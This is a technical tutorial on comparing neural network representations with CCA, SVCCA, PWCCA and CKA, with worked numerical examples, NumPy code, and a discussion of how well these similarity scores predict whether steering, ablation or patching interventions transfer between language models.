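# Comparing neural network representations with CKA and CCA, and what the scores say about interventions

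## What is being compared, and what an intervention changes

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are statistics that score, from 0 to 1, how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, arrange the same set of inputs internally. Researchers use them to test whether separately trained networks end up alike, and to find which layer of one corresponds to which layer of another. In a separate line of work, which took its current form around 2023, researchers change what a language model does by editing its internal numbers while it runs. Finding a useful edit usually takes labelled examples and some trial and error, so it would help to know whether an edit found in one model will work in another. A similarity score between the two models takes little work to compute, but how well it predicts whether the edit will work depends on what the score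 compares and what the edit changes.

### Activations as a matrix

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units, or neurons. For each input, a layer with p units produces a vector of p numbers, one per unit, called an activation. The layer's representation is the n × p matrix X obtained by running the network on n inputs, stacking the activations as rows, and subtracting each column's mean. CCA and CKA take only two such matrices as input.

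Here is an invented case with four film reviews and two units per network.

| Review | Network A, recorded | Network A, centred | Network B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| favourable, long | 5, 3 | 2, 1 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| favourable, short | 5, 1 | 2, −1 | 2, 1 |
| hostile, long | 1, 3 | −2, 1 | −2, −1 |
| hostile, short | 1, 1 | −2, −1 | −0.4, −2.2 |

In network A, the first unit tracks the verdict and the second tracks length. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and each unit rarely tracks a single property.

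With language models, researchers must also choose which tokens and depths to compare. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each block of the network reads from it and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all block outputs so far. One prompt therefore yields a vector for every token at every depth. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, use the last token, half or three quarters of the way through the model. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, average over the tokens of the text,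 and *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives each token position its own row. These choices produce different matrices, and a score for one may not hold for another.

### Why the units do not match up

Network B's representation in the table is network A's rotated, so the distance between any two reviews is the same in both networks. The two favourable reviews, for example, are exactly 2 apart in each. But no column for B equals a column for A, so comparing unit 1 in A with unit 1 in B would not reveal that the distances match.

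Trained networks pose the same problem. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two of them, together with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) point out in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* that networks that start from different random weights have no neuron-to-neuron alignment at all. The residual stream allows even more freedom. In theory, one could rotate the whole stream, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. In practice, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates do have special significance, which they tentatively attribute to Adam, a common training algorithm. This still gives no reason to expect coordinate 17 of one model to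 match coordinate 17 of another.

A usable score must therefore be invariant to relabelling and rotation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list six families of transformation to which a measure might be invariant, and note that a measure cannot distinguish representations that differ only by a transformation to which it is invariant. CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, including those that stretch some directions and shrink others. CKA is invariant to rotation and overall scaling, but not to uneven stretching. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue for CKA's narrower invariance on the grounds that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions of variation, so the relative size of directions carries information.

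CCA is a classical statistical technique. Raghu and colleagues adapted it to deep networks in 2017 as SVCCA, which first drops low-variance directions. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues introduced PWCCA, which weights each correlation by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA in 2019, crediting neuroscientists who use similar methods to compare brain areas. Much of this early work concerned image classifiers, but researchers have since turned to language models, as *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) notes. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) applied CKA to 16 language models and called it the current standard.

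### Directions, probes, maps and readouts

A direction in activation space is a list of p weights, one per unit, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. An input's value along the direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by that unit's weight. The variance along a direction is the average squared value over the centred inputs. In network A it is 4 for the verdict and 1 for length. Each principal component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the ones before it. In network A, the verdict is therefore the first component, with 80 percent of the total variance, and length is the second. Network B has the same two components, but their directions are tilted. Its verdict direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the long favourable review's value along it is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2, the same as in A.

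A probe is a simple classifier, often just a direction and a threshold, trained to read a property from activations. An even simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the mean activation of one class from the mean of the other. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tried five ways of finding a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

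A map is a function fitted to turn one model's activations into another's on the same inputs. It is usually linear, meaning each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, sometimes plus a constant. In the table, multiplying each row of A by the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) gives B exactly. For real models, researchers typically fit the map with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and some error remains.

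Similarity scores leave out the last term, the readout, which is whatever later layers compute from a representation. The readout gives a direction its effect on the output. Suppose the later layers of network B used only length. B's representation would still be an exact rotation of A's, and a probe would still find the verdict there, but pushing an activation along the verdict direction would change nothing. Something like this is normal in language models. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many distinct directions have equivalent effects on behaviour, because many small changes to an activation leave the output unchanged. A probe can therefore find information that the readout does not use, and Khan and colleagues state that an accurate probe does not establish how the model reaches its predictions.

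### Steering, ablation and patching

An intervention is a deliberate change to activations during a run, with the weights left alone.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recorded the activations for the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the second from the first. They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream at one layer while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent. Later methods average the difference over many contrasting examples.

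Ablation removes a direction from a model's activations. If v is a unit vector in that direction, ablation replaces each activation h with h − (h·v)v, which has no component along v. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, used short narratives about nine emotions to build a direction separating pleasant from unpleasant feelings, then removed it throughout Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Accuracy at classifying film-review sentences fell from 87.6 to 50.5 percent, which is about chance. Removing random directions instead lowered it by 0.1 points.

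Patching replaces activations with ones recorded on another input. Tigges and colleagues pair a sentence such as "This movie was great" with one of opposite sentiment, run the model on both, and copy activations from one run into the other. In a narrower version, they copy only the value along the sentiment direction. With a direction trained specifically for patching, this narrower patch at a single layer of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model flipped the model's sentiment prediction on 53.5 percent of pairs of real review phrases. The rate was 17 percent with the plain difference of means and under 1 percent with a random direction.

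Network A represents the long favourable review as (2, 1). Steering by (−3, 0) gives (−1, 1), ablating the verdict direction gives (0, 1), and patching in the verdict of the long hostile review gives (−2, 1). None of the three interventions changes the length coordinate.

The direction that best reveals a property can differ from the best one to push along. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference of means than the best direction for probing was.

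### Carrying an intervention to another model

An intervention found in a source model transfers if it has the corresponding effect in a target model. The two models use different coordinates and may have different numbers of dimensions, so the source's vector is usually mapped into the target's space first. For example, network A's verdict vector (1, 0) maps to (0.6, 0.8), which is network B's verdict direction. Sadeghi and Becker point out that steering vectors and probes have to be mapped differently. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes through the map from source to target. A probe is a scoring rule, so it has to go through the transpose of the map fitted from target to source. The two procedures agree for a pure rotation, but not in general.

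Armstrong and colleagues give an example of a full test. They compute the source model's refusal direction by subtracting its mean activation over 128 harmless instructions from its mean over 128 harmful ones. They fit a map on unlabelled prompts, apply it to the direction, add the result to the target model's activations as it generates text, and count how many harmless requests the target now refuses. They repeat the count with the target's own refusal direction and with random directions, because the raw count means little without both comparisons. Across 110 ordered pairs of models, the mapped direction often worked very well, but its success depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map.

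A similarity score needs none of this setup. Usama and Chang averaged CKA over 91 pairs of models, and once they had recorded each model's activations, each further pair took only a little arithmetic. Because the score is so easy to compute, people use it in place of the test. *From FusHa to Folk* (2026), a study of Arabic language models, describes representation similarity as an "intrinsic signal for transfer" between the standard language and its dialects, though it also runs probes. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) treats high CKA between layers of a larger and a smaller Llama 2 model as a sign that no strong incompatibility prevents passing knowledge between them. Neither paper is about steering vectors, but it is also tempting to make predictions about those from a similarity score.

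### Four claims behind one score

People cite a high CKA or CCA score to support four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that two models arrange the inputs similarly, that the same information is available in both, that they compute in similar ways, and that the same intervention will work in both.

CCA and CKA measure only how similarly two representations arrange the chosen inputs. The score is a summary of that similarity, and *Unraveling Syntax* cautions that CKA does not identify which features two models share.

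If one representation is an exact rotation of the other, the same information is available in both, but a high but imperfect score does not guarantee this. Deleting the length column from network A leaves linear CKA between the full and cut versions at 0.97, although no probe could recover length from the cut version. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees similarity on every task derived from the input. However, it uses a stricter definition of representational similarity, based on how well the input itself can be reconstructed, and a CKA of 0.97 is no evidence that two models meet it.

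*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives an exact analysis of how representation relates to function in two-layer linear networks. Transforming the hidden layer and undoing the transformation in the output weights leaves the function unchanged. The paper uses this freedom to arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solves its task perfectly. One hidden representation can also serve different functions. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights have less of this freedom because they have to use task-specific representations, so similarity between trained networks may still be informative. The evidence is thinner for language models. Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly. The probe predicted the correctness of other models with 66 percent accuracy, compared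 with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant subspace changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of answers. They conclude that the models share this information without using it, but the probe's accuracy is so close to the baseline that there was not much shared information to use.

For an intervention to work in the target model, the map has to send it to the right place and the target's readout has to respond to it. Radwan could read pleasantness from a direction in Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, but could steer only the Llama and Mistral models with it. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, mapped activations between three pairs of models well enough to pick the right match out of 20 almost half the time in each pair. Inserting the mapped activations into the target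 during generation had a detectable effect in only one pair. With 30 trials per pair, the other two results are weak evidence that the transfer had no effect, but they do suggest that we can infer little from the quality of a match about whether an intervention will work.

A low score can be just as misleading. If we multiply the length column of network A by ten and have the next layer divide it by ten, the new network computes exactly the same function as A. A linear map converts every steering vector for A into an equivalent one for the new network, yet linear CKA between the two is 0.28.

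## Computing canonical correlations and CKA

CCA and CKA both compare two centred matrices, X (n × p₁) and Y (n × p₂), where p₁ ≤ p₂. Each matrix has one row per input and one column per unit, and row i must describe the same input in both. CCA measures how closely weighted sums of one network's units can match weighted sums of the other's. CKA tabulates how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two tables.

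### Canonical correlations

CCA assigns a weight to every unit in the first network and adds up the weighted activations to get Xw, a column of n numbers, one per input. It does the same in the second network to get Yv. The first canonical correlation, ρ₁, is the highest correlation between Xw and Yv that any choice of weights can produce. The next, ρ₂, is the highest possible when each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own network. This continues until there are p₁ correlations, each between 0 and 1.

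Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treat each unit as a vector of n numbers, its values across the inputs, and a layer as the subspace its units span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between two such subspaces, so no trial-and-error search over weights is necessary:

1. Subtract each column's mean from X and Y.
2. Find an orthonormal basis Q_X for the columns of X: a matrix whose columns have length 1, are at right angles to one another, and span the same subspace as X. A QR decomposition, a standard routine in numerical software, produces one. Find Q_Y in the same way.
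3. Compute the p₂ × p₁ matrix Q_YᵀQ_X, where ᵀ means transpose. Its entries are the dot products between the two bases.
4. Take the singular values of that matrix. They are the canonical correlations, in descending order.

Step 4 uses the fact that every weighted sum of X's units that has length 1 can be written as Q_X s, and every such sum of Y's units as Q_Y t, where s and t are vectors of length 1. The correlation between two centred columns of length 1 is their dot product, here tᵀ(Q_YᵀQ_X)s. Its largest value over all such s and t is the largest singular value of Q_YᵀQ_X, and the remaining singular values give the later correlations.

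Morcos and colleagues get the same values another way. They compute the covariances within each layer and between the two layers, multiply the between-layer matrix on each side by the inverse square root of the corresponding within-layer matrix, and take the singular values of the result. Inverting a covariance matrix is unstable when some directions have almost no variance. Kornblith and colleagues warn that small perturbations can then change the CCA result a lot, and Klabunde and colleagues point to a version with a ridge penalty for such cases. A similar problem can arise in step 2. If one unit is an exact weighted sum of others, a plain QR routine adds directions outside the layer's subspace to the basis. A singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids this if one discards the components whose singular value is zero.

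### From a list of correlations to one score

A layer with 1,000 units yields up to 1,000 canonical correlations, and there are several ways to condense them. The simplest is the mean, which Raghu and colleagues used. Kornblith and colleagues also report the mean of the squares:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p₁) / p₁

mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p₁²) / p₁ = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖_F² / p₁

Here ‖M‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The mean squared version therefore needs only the sum of the squared entries of Q_YᵀQ_X, not its singular values. If half of the correlations are 1 and half are 0, the mean and the mean square are both 0.5, but if every correlation is 0.5, the mean is still 0.5 and the mean square is 0.25. A "CCA similarity" score is hard to compare with those in other papers if the paper doesn't specify which summary it used.

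Mean squared CCA is also the share of the variance in Q_X that a least-squares fit on Y's units explains. Replacing Q_X with X gives the ordinary R² for predicting X from Y, ‖Q_YᵀX‖_F² / ‖X‖_F², which measures how well an unpenalised linear map from Y to X fits the inputs it was fitted on. CCA weights every direction of X equally, while the regression R² weights each direction in proportion to its variance.

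Counting every direction equally is a problem if many of them are noise. Raghu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and found that they could reduce one of its 512-unit layers to 25 well-chosen directions with little loss of accuracy. Their method, SVCCA, therefore first reduces each layer to its largest principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance. It then runs CCA on these components and reports the mean correlation.

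*SVCCA* gives two versions of the threshold for keeping components. The main text refers to 99 percent of the variance, but the formula in the appendix adds up the singular values themselves. Variance is proportional to their squares, so the appendix formula keeps more components. Anyone reproducing an SVCCA score needs to know which rule the code applies.

The number of components left after discarding low-variance directions is also worth reporting. Raghu and colleagues imagine a 50-dimensional layer A and two 200-dimensional layers, B and C, that each contain A's 50 directions. The other 150 directions are noise in B but useful in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C. Discarding low-variance directions can show that B has only about 50 dimensions, but the mean correlation is still 1 in both cases because the method divides by the smaller width. B and C can therefore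 be distinguished only by their component counts.

PWCCA keeps all the directions but gives them unequal weights. Morcos and colleagues introduced it after comparing layers during training with the same layers at the end of training. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off, which suggested that the corresponding directions were not needed for the task. They argue that a plain mean will therefore usually underestimate similarity. Let hᵢ be the column of values that X's units produce with the i-th set of canonical weights, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the j-th column of X. Then:

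αᵢ = |hᵢ·x₁| + |hᵢ·x₂| + … + |hᵢ·x_p₁|

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

A direction gets a large weight if many units vary strongly along it. Morcos and colleagues orthonormalise the hᵢ again before computing the weights, because rounding errors can leave them not quite orthogonal. They report a distance, 1 minus the weighted mean, so readers should check whether a high value means similarity or difference.

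The PWCCA score can change if we exchange X and Y, because its weights come from X alone. It can also change if we rotate X, because the weights use sums of absolute values, which depend on the axes. For example, the coordinates of (5, 0) add up to 5, but if we rotate the vector to (3, 4), they add up to 7. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations removes this dependence and turns the formula into the regression R² above.

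### CKA from Gram matrices

CKA starts from the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K_ij is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. It is large and positive when the two activations point the same way from the average, and negative when they point in opposite ways. For network A in the film-review example, K is:

| | favourable, long | favourable, short | hostile, long | hostile, short |
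|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable, long | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| favourable, short | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| hostile, long | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| hostile, short | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

The top-left entry is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Network B, the rotated copy of A, has the same Gram matrix. The Gram matrix is n × n, so the two networks can have different numbers of units.

The next step is to centre K. Let H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is an n × n matrix of ones. Then HKH is K with its row and column means subtracted and its overall mean added back. Because X already has centred columns, every row of K sums to zero and HKH = K. Centring changes K for other measures of similarity between inputs, as in the RBF version below.

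The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares the two centred matrices:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of all n² products of matching entries in the centred K and the centred L. HSIC is therefore large when the same pairs of inputs are similar in both networks. With plain dot products, HSIC equals the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of X and every unit of Y. Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent.

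HSIC depends on the units of measurement. Doubling every activation in X multiplies it by four, so it needs a normalisation:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

This is the cosine similarity between the centred matrices, with each treated as a list of n² numbers. Cortes and Mohri (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, used this quantity to choose kernels (functions that measure the similarity of two inputs) for classification and regression. Kornblith and colleagues identify linear CKA with the RV coefficient, a statistic from the 1970s.

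This formula gives the earlier score of 0.97 for network A and the copy without the length column. Every entry of the copy's Gram matrix is 4 or −4, with the same signs as in the table above. The products of matching entries add up to 256, the squared entries of K add up to 272, and the squared entries of L add up to 256. Dividing each sum by (n − 1)² = 9 gives the three HSIC values. The nines cancel, so CKA = 256 / √(272 × 256) = 0.97. Mean CCA for the same pair is exactly 1, because the copy has only one direction and A contains it.

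In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) divide by n² and by the number of units instead of by (n − 1)², and these factors also cancel. They prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so the error in a score from a sample of inputs has to be checked separately.

### The cheap form

Gram matrices become unwieldy with many inputs. For 100,000 tokens, K has ten billion entries and takes up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Reordering the factors inside a trace leaves its value unchanged, so tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖_F². Substituting this into the definition gives the usual formula for linear CKA:

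CKA = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The matrices in this version have one row and one column per unit. With 4,096 units in each layer, each matrix takes up about 67 megabytes, however many tokens there are. Computing time grows only linearly with n, which Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *SOTAlign*, count as a practical advantage for matching image and text models in large batches. The Gram version gives the same number and requires less computation when there are fewer inputs than units.

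In Python, with the NumPy library, the calculations take a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np

def centre(X):
    return X - X.mean(axis=0)

def canonical_correlations(X, Y):
    Qx, _ = np.linalg.qr(centre(X))
    Qy, _ = np.linalg.qr(centre(Y))
    return np.linalg.svd(Qy.T @ Qx, compute_uv=False)

def linear_cka(X, Y):
    X, Y = centre(X), centre(Y)
    cross = np.linalg.norm(Y.T @ X) ** 2
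    return cross / (np.linalg.norm(X.T @ X) * np.linalg.norm(Y.T @ Y))
```

The CCA function requires that no unit be an exact weighted sum of the others, for the reason given above. The CKA function doesn't require this because it doesn't compute an inverse or a basis.

A convolutional image network produces a grid of values for each of several channels, so researchers have to choose what counts as a row, as they do with tokens in language models. When comparing the same layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues treat each grid position as a separate input. When comparing different layers, whose grids may not line up, they treat each position in each channel as a separate unit.

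### The RBF kernel

A dot product is only one way to measure how similar two inputs are. The most common alternative for CKA is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here xᵢ is the activation for input i. The similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. RBF CKA fills K and L with these values and uses the HSIC formula, this time with the centring step because the matrices are not already centred. The form that needs less computation does not apply to RBF CKA.

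Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, separately for each network. Multiplying all activations by a constant then doesn't change the score, whereas it would if σ were a fixed number. In network A, the distance between two reviews is 2 if only their length differs, 4 if only their verdict differs and 4.47 if both differ, so the median is 4. With σ at 0.4 of the median, the three similarities are 0.46, 0.04 and 0.02, so the kernel separates the closest pairs from the rest but hardly distinguishes between the other two distances. At 0.2 of the median, even the closest pairs have a similarity of only 0.04, so each review is similar to almost nothing but itself.

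As the bandwidth σ grows, RBF CKA converges to linear CKA. Alvarez proved this in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, and Alvarez (2026) traces it to the geometry of the kernel in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. When σ is large, the exponential is close to 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ². Centring removes the constant 1, and the centred matrix of −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2 is identical to the centred matrix of dot products. The difference between the two scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². How soon it becomes negligible depends on the ratio of the largest distance between two inputs to the median distance. If a few inputs have extreme activations, this ratio is high and the two scores can disagree over a wider range of bandwidths.

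Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they adopted linear CKA as their default. Linear CKA has no bandwidth to choose, which makes scores easier to compare between papers.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had been comparing tables of pairwise similarity for a decade before deep learning researchers adopted CKA. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they record responses to a set of stimuli, compute the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli, and measure how well the distances in one brain area or model agree with those in another. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes the original proposal as taking the rank correlation between the entries above the diagonals of the two distance tables.

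*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA that centres two tables of squared Euclidean distances and compares them by cosine similarity. Each squared distance can be written in dot products as D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. The first two terms are constant along a row or a column, so centring removes them and leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The factor −2 cancels in the cosine. In network A, the first row of squared distances is 0, 4, 16, 20. Every row and column has a mean of 10, so centring subtracts 10 and gives −10, −6, 6, 10, which is −2 times the first row of K. RBF CKA is likewise equivalent to a form of RSA in which large distances level off.

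Most published RSA scores omit the centring, so they are not interchangeable with CKA scores. For example, one network might represent inputs 1 and 2 identically and input 3 differently, while another places input 3 halfway between inputs 1 and 2. Linear CKA between these networks is 0, but the cosine between their uncentred tables of squared distances is 1/3, which Williams notes is the lowest possible value for three points in a plane. The cosine between two such tables is always above 0 because distances are never negative.

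### CKA as variance-weighted CCA

CCA and CKA look like unrelated procedures, but Kornblith and colleagues put them in a common form. Decompose each representation into its principal components. Let aᵢ be the column of values that X's inputs take along its i-th component, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the squared length of that column before scaling. Since the columns are centred, λᵢ is n times the variance along the component. Let bⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then:

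mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Both formulas sum the squared correlations between every component of X and every component of Y. CCA weights all pairs equally, while CKA weights each pair by the product of the two components' variances. If one component has ten times the standard deviation of another in both networks, its variance is a hundred times as large in each, so CKA gives a match along it ten thousand times as much weight.

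When the layers have the same width, CKA computed on Q_X and Q_Y instead of X and Y equals the mean squared canonical correlation, because this substitution sets all the variances equal. SVCCA and PWCCA were also attempts to reduce the influence of low-variance directions, but CKA treats the two networks symmetrically and needs no matrix decomposition.

Adding a ridge penalty κ to CCA gives a continuous range of measures between CCA and CKA. The penalty multiplies each component's contribution by λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the component's variance, so components with variance well above κ count almost fully and those well below it hardly count. Without a penalty, the result is mean squared CCA. As κ grows in both networks, the suitably normalised result approaches CKA. Penalising only X gives the regression R² in the limit. Kornblith and colleagues advise against using the intermediate versions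 for exploratory work, because the penalty is one more thing to choose and makes the meaning of "similar" less clear.

### Two worked pairs

Two small examples show how far apart the scores can be. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be centred columns of length 1 at right angles to one another. With four inputs, one choice is:

u₁ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), u₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), u₃ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

For the film reviews, u₁ would be the verdict, u₂ the length, and u₃ some property that the first and last reviews have and the other two lack. Each column's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is 0. The results below hold for any number of inputs.

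**Pair 1** is X = [10u₁, u₂] and Y = [10u₁, u₃]. Both networks have a large direction for the verdict. The small direction is for length in X and for the unrelated property in Y.

For CCA, dividing each column by its length gives the orthonormal bases Q_X = [u₁, u₂] and Q_Y = [u₁, u₃], because the columns are already at right angles. The rows of Q_YᵀQ_X are (u₁·u₁, u₁·u₂) = (1, 0) and (u₃·u₁, u₃·u₂) = (0, 0). The singular values of this matrix, 1 and 0, are the canonical correlations, and their mean is 0.5.

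For CKA, the rows of YᵀX are (100, 0) and (0, 0), so ‖YᵀX‖_F² = 100² = 10,000. XᵀX has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖_F = √(100² + 1²) = √10,001. YᵀY is the same. CKA is therefore 10,000 / 10,001 = 0.9999.

**Pair 2** is X = [10u₁, u₂] and Y = [u₁, 10u₂]. Both networks represent only verdict and length, but the large direction is verdict in X and length in Y.

For CCA, dividing the columns by their lengths now gives Q_X = Q_Y = [u₁, u₂]. Then Q_YᵀQ_X is the identity matrix, so both canonical correlations and their mean are 1.

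For CKA, the rows of YᵀX are (u₁·10u₁, u₁·u₂) = (10, 0) and (10u₂·10u₁, 10u₂·u₂) = (0, 10), so ‖YᵀX‖_F² = 10² + 10² = 200. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and YᵀY is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, so both Frobenius norms are again √10,001. CKA is therefore 200 / 10,001 ≈ 0.02.

The variance-weighted formula explains these numbers. In Pair 1, the shared verdict direction contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 to the numerator, and the mismatch between the small directions barely lowers the score because their weight is only 1 × 1. In Pair 2, both directions match perfectly, but each is large in one network and small in the other, so together they contribute only 100 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 200 out of a possible 10,001.

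The other measures spread out between these extremes:

| Measure | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 1 | 0 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of summed singular values | 0.5 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 1 |
| Regression R², predicting X from Y | 0.99 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.02 |

The SVCCA rows show how much the threshold rule can affect the score. In each network, the large direction has 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01 percent, which just reaches the threshold, so the variance rule drops the small direction. In Pair 1 that leaves u₁ in both networks, and the score is 1. In Pair 2 it leaves u₁ in X and u₂ in Y, and the score is 0. The appendix formula instead uses the singular values, which are 10 and 1. The large direction then makes up only 10/11 of the total, or 91 percent, so both directions are kept. Raising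 the variance threshold to 99.5 percent would also keep both. These examples were built to sit close to the threshold, but a real layer usually has some direction close to it too.

For PWCCA in Pair 1, the weights are α₁ = |u₁·10u₁| + |u₁·u₂| = 10 and α₂ = |u₂·10u₁| + |u₂·u₂| = 1. The score is (10 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 11 = 0.91.

CCA and CKA are both correct here. The two representations in Pair 1 have nearly identical distances between inputs but share only half of their directions. In Pair 2, either representation can be converted exactly into the other by stretching one direction and shrinking the second, but the distances between inputs are very different. The effect of steering in either pair depends on the readout.

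### Which changes leave a score alone

The measures differ because they are invariant to different changes. Adding a constant to a unit changes none of them, because of the centring. For the other changes, this table gives the results from Kornblith and colleagues, except in the row for PWCCA. They list PWCCA as not invariant to rotation or to invertible linear change, which is true for changes to X. But its weights come from X alone, so the same changes to Y have no effect.

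| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean or mean squared | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | changes to Y only | yes | changes to Y only |
| Regression R², predicting X from Y | yes | yes | changes to Y only |
| Linear HSIC | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
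| RBF CKA | yes | if σ is a fraction of the median distance | no |

An invertible linear change multiplies X by a matrix A that has an inverse, so it cannot remove a direction. Reordering the units counts as a rotation or reflection in this table.

Raghu and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore every such change. The next layer can undo any of them, as in the earlier example of a length column multiplied by ten. If that layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged, since XAA⁻¹W = XW. The two networks compute the same function, so on this view the score should not drop after the change.

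The argument for ignoring every invertible change to X requires a layer that applies its weights directly to X. Most current language models first rescale each residual-stream vector to a standard length. A rotation doesn't change lengths, but an uneven stretch changes them by a different factor for each input, and no single new weight matrix can cancel that exactly. So the argument is weaker for the residual stream than for the simpler networks it was first made about.

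Kornblith and colleagues object on different grounds, treating scale as part of what a network has learned. Two networks related by A may compute the same function after training, but they would not have trained in the same way. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. If training stops early, or if the network has more parameters than the data can determine, the solution depends on the scale of those inputs. Rotating the activations does not change the range of outcomes, given the usual symmetric random starting weights.

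They also offer evidence that scale is consistent across networks. They trained two copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier from different random initializations and plotted the test images along the first two principal components of the same layer in each. The two plots looked alike. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the networks shared about ten directions, the same as the number of classes, and these were mostly the directions with the largest variance. In translation transformers, they found differences of scale between two types of sublayer that recurred across separately trained models. CCA could not detect these differences, because rescaling each unit does not change the CCA value.

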